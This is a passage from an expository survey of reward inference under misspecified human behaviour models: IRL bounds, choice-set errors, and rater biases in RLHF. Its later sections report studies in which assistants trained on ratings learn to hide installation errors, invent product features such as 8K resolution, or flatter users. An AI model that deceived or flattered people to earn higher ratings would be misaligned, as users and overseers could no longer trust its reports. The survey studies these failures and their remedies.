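The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. At γ = 0.9, candidate A is at distance 0 from the true rewards and candidate C at distance 1. Candidate B is at 0.5, because it makes her indifferent. For the film viewer, exchanging the values of comedies and documentaries also gives a distance of 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60° between the two standardised reward functions. (Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but a right angle would give about 0.71.)

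Ordinary distance between reward functions would be a poor guide to regret. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing any decision, while two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. The STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case regret. If it is small, no switch to a policy the inferred rewards favour can lose much, as a share of the gap between the person's best and worst policies, and if it is large, at least one such switch loses a lot.

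An assumed model is ε-robust if the inferred reward function is always within ε of the true one. Skalse and Abate give a necessary and sufficient condition for this when the observer assumes the Boltzmann or maximum-entropy model. For every reward function the person might have, she must behave exactly as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of her real one. The two reward functions may differ by any amount of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and rescaling, plus one further change of limited size. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a corrected form of this condition, in which the limit is sin(2 arcsin ε) times the length of the smallest version of the reward function, or about 20% of that length when ε is 0.1.

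This condition answers the question completely but is hard to use, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. It comes close to restating that the error is small when the person acts as if her rewards were only slightly different. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes something similar about its experts, and finds that the expert's own loss grows with the square of the gap between the two reward functions. But behaviour alone can't establish that the gap is small, because the smoker who looks only one day ahead acts, in every environment, like a far-sighted woman with very different rewards.

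The 2024 paper shows that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible if γ or the transition function is wrong, however small the error. This differs from the expectation in the 2023 paper.

Skalse and Abate also consider a model that predicts almost the right probability for every action. They prove that this doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one if small changes in reward always cause small changes in behaviour, as they do in the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models. Suppose the reward for smoking is 0.01 higher than the reward for abstaining. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that the smoker will smoke 50.25% of the time. If the reward were 0.01 lower instead, it would predict 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to mistake one reward function for its opposite.

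This example is less alarming than the theorem, since she has almost nothing to lose either way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the proof demonstrates a problem only for reward functions close to zero, which are unlikely, and suggests excluding them. Excluding reward functions with small numbers is not enough, because large numbers can cancel. Candidate B has rewards of 9 and −10, but at γ = 0.9 they cancel, so she neither gains nor loses by going. A useful restriction would have to concern how much is at stake in her choices.

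### A bound on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the ones the model predicts, which is 0 if the two are identical and grows as the predictions get worse. They measure the error in the inferred reward function by the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones.

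The first result is that, for any data set in a problem with continuous actions and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose inferred rewards have a squared error more than half the largest possible. This holds even though every action in the data is one she was most likely to take.

In one example from Hong and colleagues, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter determines which end she prefers. The observer sees her choose 1 and infers that she prefers high numbers. In fact she prefers low ones, but is strongly drawn to a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, this bias hardly affects her overall behaviour, so the observer's model of how she chooses is almost right. They consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the choices that happen to be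 observed. Most choices in a longer record would fall outside the interval.

Their main result averages over the data sets that the person might produce. It requires that exactly one set of reward parameters fits best, and that both the real and the assumed policies are strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The error then satisfies

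expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

where the divergence is an average over the states she visits, and compares her behaviour with what the assumed model predicts for her true rewards.

Suppose the observer in the dentist example knows that the visit has a reward of −8 and that the later benefit is between 5 and 15. If it assumes a γ of 0.8, it infers a benefit of 11.25 instead of 10, a squared error of about 1.6. The divergence is 0.11 and c is 0.0033, so the bound is 68. If it assumes a γ of 0.89, the squared error is 0.013 and the bound is 0.61. The bound is very loose, but improving the assumed γ from 0.8 to 0.89 reduces it by a factor of about 110 and reduces the squared error by slightly more.

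Hong and colleagues also prove that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in γ or in the transition probabilities, but the constants can be very large. In a problem with five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a true γ of 0.98, assuming a γ of 0.97 gives an upper bound of 500. A model that gave all five actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

### Whether people meet the conditions

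Log-concavity implies that if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues find this natural, since someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if chocolate gets better. But they also give a counterexample, a navigation problem on a 3 × 3 grid where going up is the best action when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

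Temptation can have the same effect. Beth, the diner, foresees that she would give in at the doughnut shop on the direct route to the café. Suppose she picks among her three routes by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. If a café meal is worth 2 to her, she takes the direct route 35% of the time. If it is worth 10, the figure falls to 26%, because she now wants to reach the café and takes the long way round. If it is worth 12, the figure rises to 43%, because she can trust herself to walk past the doughnuts.

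With unlimited data, the bound requires only that the assumed model be log-concave, so it can still hold when the person behaves oddly. This is of limited help because the policy in the grid example is nearly optimal, and observers usually assume that kind of policy. An observer who modelled Beth's temptation correctly would also lose the guarantee.

The other condition assumes that a single set of reward parameters fits best, which rules out potential shaping. Hong and colleagues treat the ambiguity from potential shaping as a separate subject. Skalse and Abate object that there is no unique best fit in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues never establish whether log-concavity usually holds.

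### Simulated and human pilots

Hong and colleagues tested whether small errors in the model cause small errors in the inferred rewards when the bias isn't designed to do harm. In three small grids, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, with lava on the way and a 30% chance that any move went astray. The observer had to infer the goal's value. Some simulated people underestimated how often moves went astray, and others used a γ that was too low. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence, and small divergences came with small errors.

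They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues also used. The unknown was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft or had not finished learning to fly it.

They then collected landings from ten people, at least some of them colleagues at Berkeley, and trained a program to imitate the whole group. People tended not to account properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. For the assumed model, they mixed the imitator's policy with a nearly optimal one. As the imitator's share increased, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate, and there was no sign that a small error in the model could cause a large error in the reward.

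This supports the hopeful view, but the test was easy. It improved the models by mixing in the right answer, whereas a psychologist who improves a theory may correct one bias and leave another that used to offset it. The observer had only one number to infer, so it could not trade one reward against another as the observer in the dentist example can. Imitating ten people as a group also removes the differences between them.

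By contrast, Chan and colleagues found large losses when they modelled strongly biased behaviour as Boltzmann-rational. The two findings are compatible because the models Chan and colleagues assumed were very inaccurate.

### Why the two results sound opposed

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises the first line of work as showing that a wrong behavioural model almost always yields a wrong reward function, and cites Hong and colleagues only for their negative results. This is too pessimistic about both, because the Boltzmann model identifies the right optimal policies for many people who don't fit it, and Hong and colleagues' main result is the bound.

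The observer in the dentist example can illustrate both lines of work, depending on what it knows beforehand. The true benefit is 10. The last column shows which rewards would fit her behaviour but make going a mistake at her real γ of 0.9.

| Assumed γ | Inferred benefit if the visit is known to be −8 | Misleading rewards if neither is known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11.25 | Visit above 9, afterwards below −10 |
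| 0.89 | 10.11 | Visit above 90, afterwards below −100 |
| 0.899 | 10.01 | Visit above 900, afterwards below −1,000 |

Hong and colleagues' result applies to the middle column, where one number is unknown and the error in estimating it shrinks as the mistake in the assumed model shrinks. Skalse and Abate's result applies to the last column, where a misleading reward function exists however close the assumed γ is to the true one. When the two are close, though, only extreme reward functions can mislead, as with a mild present bias. Skalse and Abate allow for prior knowledge that rules these out. If a set of plausible reward functions has a 95% probability of containing the true one, and the observer always picks from that set, then robustness within the set gives a guarantee that holds with 95% probability.

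The difference therefore comes partly from comparing a worst case with an average, and partly from whether potential shaping counts as an error. The choice of distance also matters. Hong and colleagues' squared distance would penalise an observer that got every reward right except for doubling the scale, while the STARC distance gives errors about a woman who barely cares which way she decides as much weight as errors about one with a great deal at stake.

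They also have different uses in mind. The STARC distance measures regret in a particular environment. Hong and colleagues want rewards that someone can use elsewhere, and they measure parameters because some environments magnify small disagreements. This magnification has a limit if γ is fixed, because regret is then at most a fixed multiple of the largest error in any reward. Accurate parameters are therefore worth having, provided that small errors in them mean small errors in the rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that nobody can guarantee them from behaviour in one environment, even with the right model, if the reward function is otherwise unrestricted. (They have shown much the same for people whom an observer correctly models as hyperbolic discounters.)

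In practice, the effect of a slightly wrong model depends on how much the observer already knows about the rewards. A nearly correct model is probably good enough to find one unknown number in a familiar task, but it is a weak basis for inferring a whole reward function that someone will use under new conditions.

### Good predictions and wrong values

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) argues against relying on tests of a model's predictions to detect harmful errors. Machine learning is good at predicting observable quantities, but when a model is misspecified, accurate predictions give little assurance that it is right about hidden quantities, such as a person's values.

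In the dentist example, the observer correctly predicts that the patient will go 73% of the time, because fitting the rewards to the data makes them compensate for the model's error. The error shows up only when her behavior is compared with what the model would predict from her true rewards, which is 50%. Hong and colleagues' bound uses this comparison, but an observer can't make it without already knowing those rewards.

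More data from the same situation makes the prediction more precise but does not reduce the error. Predictions for new situations are a better test, though not a conclusive one. For example, if the benefits of the check-up arrived a step later, candidate A would predict that she goes 31% of the time, but she would go 52% of the time.

### Options the person never considered

The observer can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing among. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper, larger one in a dull packet. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

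Under the Boltzmann model, a wrong list of options changes what each choice implies. Suppose β = 1 and the robot starts with even odds on whether she prefers the flashy packet or the other one by 1 unit of reward. Each time she buys the flashy packet, the robot multiplies the odds that she prefers it by e, so after ten purchases they are about 22,000 to 1. If she only ever saw the flashy packet, the odds should still be even.

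Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best demonstration from her own list, and a robot interpreted it using a different list. Regret here is the reward earned by a robot that knew the right list minus the reward earned by this robot, so it can be negative.

| Was the best demonstration on the person's list? | The robot's list | Mean regret |
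|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Did both | −0.001 |
| No | Added options she didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Did both | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most mistakes about the list changed nothing. The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would choose the same demonstration from either list, swapping her list with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain. The expected regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

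The last row includes cases where the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. In these cases, the person had only bad routes available and chose the one that crossed slightly less lava. The robot's list omitted the worse route she had rejected and included shorter routes with less lava that she couldn't have taken. Her choice was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that she wanted a long walk through lava. The average regret of 2.06 over 24 runs depends heavily on a few such cases, and the largest regret was 24.7.

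Most of these lists were random, but Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic mistake. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since most people take a goal to be the place to stop. The robot's model treated the goal as one feature among others, so it included routes that avoided the lava altogether among her options. This mistake produced a regret of 0.67.

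They suggest that designers should err towards assuming a long list of options, since this makes the worst case less likely. In the peanuts example, however, the robot's mistake was to assume too many options. A long list keeps the robot from overlooking options the person rejected, but it also leads the robot to treat everything she failed to notice as something she rejected. If she picks something that isn't on the list, the robot can detect that the list is wrong. Otherwise it may have to ask her whether she saw the other packet.

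## Biased comparisons and ratings in the training of language models

Developers use comparisons between answers to train language models, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, who may be paid workers or ordinary users, say which of two answers to a prompt is better, so the options they chose between are known. The developers fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to these judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The judgements are choices, so a rater's biases can distort the inferred rewards just as a smoker's habits can.

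### The Boltzmann model with two options

If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), developers usually assume that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(A) − r(B)]))

This logistic formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is the Boltzmann formula for two options. The Boltzmann probability of choosing A is exp(β r(A)) / [exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))], and dividing the top and bottom by exp(β r(A)) gives the logistic formula above. With β = 1, the fitted reward gap between two answers is the logarithm of the ratio of their votes. If raters choose A 73% of the time, the gap is ln(73/27), or about 1.

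Comparisons can narrow down a person's objective more than demonstrations do. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain that if Boltzmann-rational raters compare whole sequences of events and see everything that happened, their choices determine the total reward of every sequence up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best behaviour.

Random rater error shrinks the fitted reward gap between two responses but doesn't change its sign. Suppose response A's true reward is 1 higher than response B's. If half the raters choose at random, A's share of the votes falls from 73% to 62%, and the fitted gap falls from 1 to 0.47.

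A shared bias can reverse the sign of the fitted gap between A and B. Suppose A is better by 1 but B is longer, and 70% of raters judge as if the extra length were worth 2. B looks better to those raters by 1, so they choose A only 27% of the time. Across all raters, A wins 41% of the votes, and the fitted gap is −0.37 instead of 1. More data makes this error more certain. The chance that most votes favour A is about 2% with 100 votes and about two in a billion with 1,000.

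Raters can share a bias without influencing one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. They propose a way to test this but have no measurements yet. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if raters systematically favour answers that agree with the user, agreement can earn a higher reward even with unlimited data.

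### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

Researchers often set the rationality parameter β to 1 for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimate it separately for each kind. They ask a person to give feedback according to a reward function they chose, find the β that best explains her answers, and use that β to infer unknown rewards. In simulated grids, this worked much better than setting β to 1 when the feedback was very noisy.

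Overestimating β was more harmful than underestimating it. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that A is better than B by 1 or that B is better than A by 1, and the person picks the worse one by mistake. The observer's odds against the truth become 1.6 to 1 if they assume β = 0.5, but 148 to 1 if they assume β = 5.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β reduced regret for people who were short-sighted or who cared mostly about the best moment of an experience, but not for optimists. Even where it helped, fitting β often did much worse than knowing the actual bias. For very short-sighted people (γ = 0.1), the Boltzmann model could reproduce the behaviour closely, but many different reward functions fit about equally well.

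Whether comparisons reveal more than demonstrations depends on β. Suppose a shopper values one item in a shop at 1 and the other 99 at 0, and an observer knows that the valued item is one of four candidates. A demonstration lets the shopper choose from all 100 items, whereas a comparison offers her two of the four candidates.

| β | Information from a demonstration | Information from a comparison |
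|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 nats | 0.35 nats |
| 1 | 0.007 nats | 0.055 nats |

At β = 10, a person almost always picks the item she wants, so her choice identifies it. At β = 1, she usually picks something irrelevant, so it is better to limit her options. Ghosal and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback.

They then tested seven people, using slippery controls that made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. The sample is very small, and the method requires people to act convincingly on someone else's goal.

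Fitting β would not solve the problem with the longer answer. Any positive β rescales the gap of −0.37 but keeps it negative, so B still ranks higher.

### Lowering β for judgements that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each judgement its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is another language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. In the larger of the two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A choice with D = 0.2 then has a β of 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 has a β of 0.002, so β is close to 1 or 0 unless D is near θ.

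Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 30,000 covering 29, after they left out stereotyping. One famous example describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. The researchers reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, then created artificial labels that marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. The table shows how often a small language model, Mistral-7B, gave the correct answer.

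| Training | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Biased labels, β = 1 | 1.8% | about 10% |
| Biased labels, β adjusted | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did about as badly as β = 1. With five biased labels for every correct one, the adjusted method still reached 53.5% on CogBias. The BRU result of 49.2% is much less impressive, because guessing between two answers would score about the same and the test had only 21 questions.

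No human rater took part, and the biased answer was wrong by construction. The detector also nearly supplied the correct answers itself. For CogBias, it received both answers and rated which was more biased. The researchers had first used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse its scores where it was systematically wrong. Compared with β = 1, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the detector was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four on which it was near chance. When the researchers scored only whether a BRU question was likely to provoke bias, and not which answer the rater had chosen, accuracy fell back to about 9%.

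Ignoring a biased judgement is also different from correcting it. Suppose a longer answer is better by 1, and every rater adds another 1 for its length, so they choose it 88% of the time. If the detector gives those choices a D of 0.6 and the others a D of 0.2, the fitted reward depends almost entirely on the 12% of votes for the shorter answer, so the shorter answer comes out ahead by about 4.7. Correcting the bias would mean subtracting 1 from the gap of 2 that the votes imply. This would give the correct gap of 1 and use all the votes, but the observer would need to know the size of the bias, and a probability that a judgement is biased doesn't provide that.

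Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but they defend doing so for biases that psychologists have studied for decades. Their defense is convincing for the Linda problem, where probability theory settles the answer, but less so for present bias, where people disagree about which preference is the mistake.

### A bias that all raters share

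Another approach estimates how much each rater favours some feature of an answer, such as its length. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that comparisons can show how raters' biases differ but not the level of bias they share.

Suppose one rater overrates long answers by 2 points and another by 1. If their comparisons overlap, their votes reveal the 1-point difference between them. But they would cast the same votes if they overrated long answers by 1 and 0 and long answers really were worth 1 point more. Someone therefore has to make an assumption about the bias they share, either by keeping long answers as common as they were before training or by setting a target. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision, which fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone cannot show what counts as a mistake.

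Researchers tested a new method against direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one experiment, each answer ended with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated raters favoured some names. DPO raised the probability of a favoured kind of name from 0.5 to 0.96, and the new method removed 81% to 95% of that shift. The right result was easy to identify because the split was even before training.

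With 227 real raters, the method removed about half of the extra length that DPO produced, without reducing judged quality. Nobody knows whether half is the right amount, since the extra length may have improved some answers.

### Beliefs about what an agent can do

A rater's comparisons can also depend on how well she expects the agent to carry out each option. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose the time saved on the short road is worth 1 and a crash is worth −20. A rater who thinks the car would crash 10% of the time values the short road at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so she prefers the long one. An observer who assumes she expects perfect driving would conclude that she likes long journeys.

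Their model keeps the logistic formula but replaces the reward of what the rater saw with the advantage of each action. The advantage is how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour from that point, assuming the agent will drive as the rater expects. The best beliefs for a rater are those that lead to the best trained agent. If the agent can't learn to drive perfectly, it may not be best for the rater to expect perfect driving.

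The experiment used a small grid with cliffs, simulated raters, and an agent that made some of its moves at random. The table shows the agent's average return after training.

| Random moves by the agent | Rater expects no random moves | Rater expects the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs tended to help when the agent was clumsy, because overconfident raters taught it to walk near the cliffs. But they didn't always help: when 10% of the agent's moves were random, overconfidence gave the better result.

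The researchers then asked people to compare videos of faster and more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it crash, and a third saw neither video. After excluding people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, they analysed 138 participants. Those who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third.

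This is reasonable evidence that raters take an agent's abilities into account. But a video of a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general. The participants' written comments expressed more concern about the car's skills, which supports the researchers' interpretation but doesn't rule out the other. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour, because showing only its best moments would manipulate their judgements.

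### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also be wrong about what an agent has already done. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose leaving the computer alone is worth 0 to the user, a failed installation −2, and a failed installation with the error hidden −3. If the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so she values the outcome at −0.3. She therefore rates a hidden failure 1.7 above a visible one, although it is actually 1 worse, so RLHF will teach the assistant to hide its errors.

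A suspicious user causes the opposite problem. If she takes a silent log to mean that the assistant did nothing, the assistant can earn a better rating by printing a long report of a successful installation, even though she would rather not read one. Suppose the same events always look the same to the rater, and some behaviour gets the best ratings without truly being best. Lang and colleagues prove that, compared with truly best behaviour that doesn't get the best ratings, it makes her overestimate the results more, sacrifices real value to make her underestimate them less, or does both.

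Even an observer who knew the user's beliefs and accounted for them might not be able to determine her rewards. Suppose a hidden failure were worth 9 more to her and leaving the computer alone 1 less. If she thought a silent log had a 0.1 chance of hiding a failure and a 0.9 chance of meaning that the assistant had done nothing, her opinion of the log would stay the same, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1, but hiding failures would now be a good idea. Her opinion of a log that clearly showed the assistant had done nothing would distinguish the two sets of rewards. In simulations of four such cases, ordinary RLHF never learned the best behaviour, and a version that modelled the user's beliefs learned it in three.

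*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a person's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball, because it isn't realistic to specify the person's probability for every possible sequence of events. In an early RLHF experiment, raters watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. An observer who knew about this mistake could interpret the raters' praise as praise for grasping.

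The rater's beliefs about the features have to vary separately. If she always assumes that tidy code works, her ratings show only the combined value of tidiness and working. One example that she believes to be tidy but broken is enough to separate the two values. Lang and Forré suggest using AI models to represent raters' beliefs but have not tested this.

### Judging an answer before its consequences

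A rating at the end of a conversation depends on the rater's forecast of what will follow, and the assistant can influence that forecast. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on such immediate ratings. During training, the ratings rose while the real value to the shopper fell below zero. When a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, one assistant falsely claimed that two of the televisions had it.

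Their alternative is to simulate what happens after the purchase and collect the rating then. The simulation does not depend on what the assistant said about the product, so exaggeration no longer raises the rating. They compared the two kinds of assistant in a study with 200 online participants, who rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs.

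| Assistant trained on | Rating before | Rating after | Real value (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one was far more useful. But the training ratings came from a language model simulating a human rater, so the study shows how people respond to the finished assistants, not how well people's own later ratings would train one.

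The shoppers' mistake was also unusually easy to correct, because they wanted the same television before and after buying it and the outcome settled a question of fact. Waiting to see the outcome would not settle which of a smoker's conflicting preferences counts.

Some consequences of an answer fall on people who never rate it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated flattering answers about a personal conflict more highly but became less willing to repair the relationship. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues more generally that a single judgement at the time of use can mislead when the consequences come later.

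### Raters who want different things

A single reward model can misrepresent a group of raters even when the raters are unbiased. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say that pooling the raters' comparisons produces the reward function of a "mythical user".

Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer answer A, which is worth 0.1 more to them than B, and 40% strongly prefer B, which is worth 1 more to them than A. B is better on average by 0.34. If everyone has β = 5, the majority often choose B by mistake while the minority almost never choose A, so B wins 62% of the votes. With β = 20, the majority make fewer mistakes and A wins 53%. The more rational raters produce a worse result because the majority's frequent mistakes had reflected how weak their preference was.

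*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that, when there are more than two answers, standard preference learning ranks each one by its average probability of beating the others. This is a voting rule called the Borda count, and it doesn't always pick the answer with the highest average value.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no training method can avoid this problem entirely. When β = 5, there are groups of users for whom every method achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average value. An observer who knows a Boltzmann-rational person's β could infer how strongly she prefers one answer to another if she judged the same pair many times independently.
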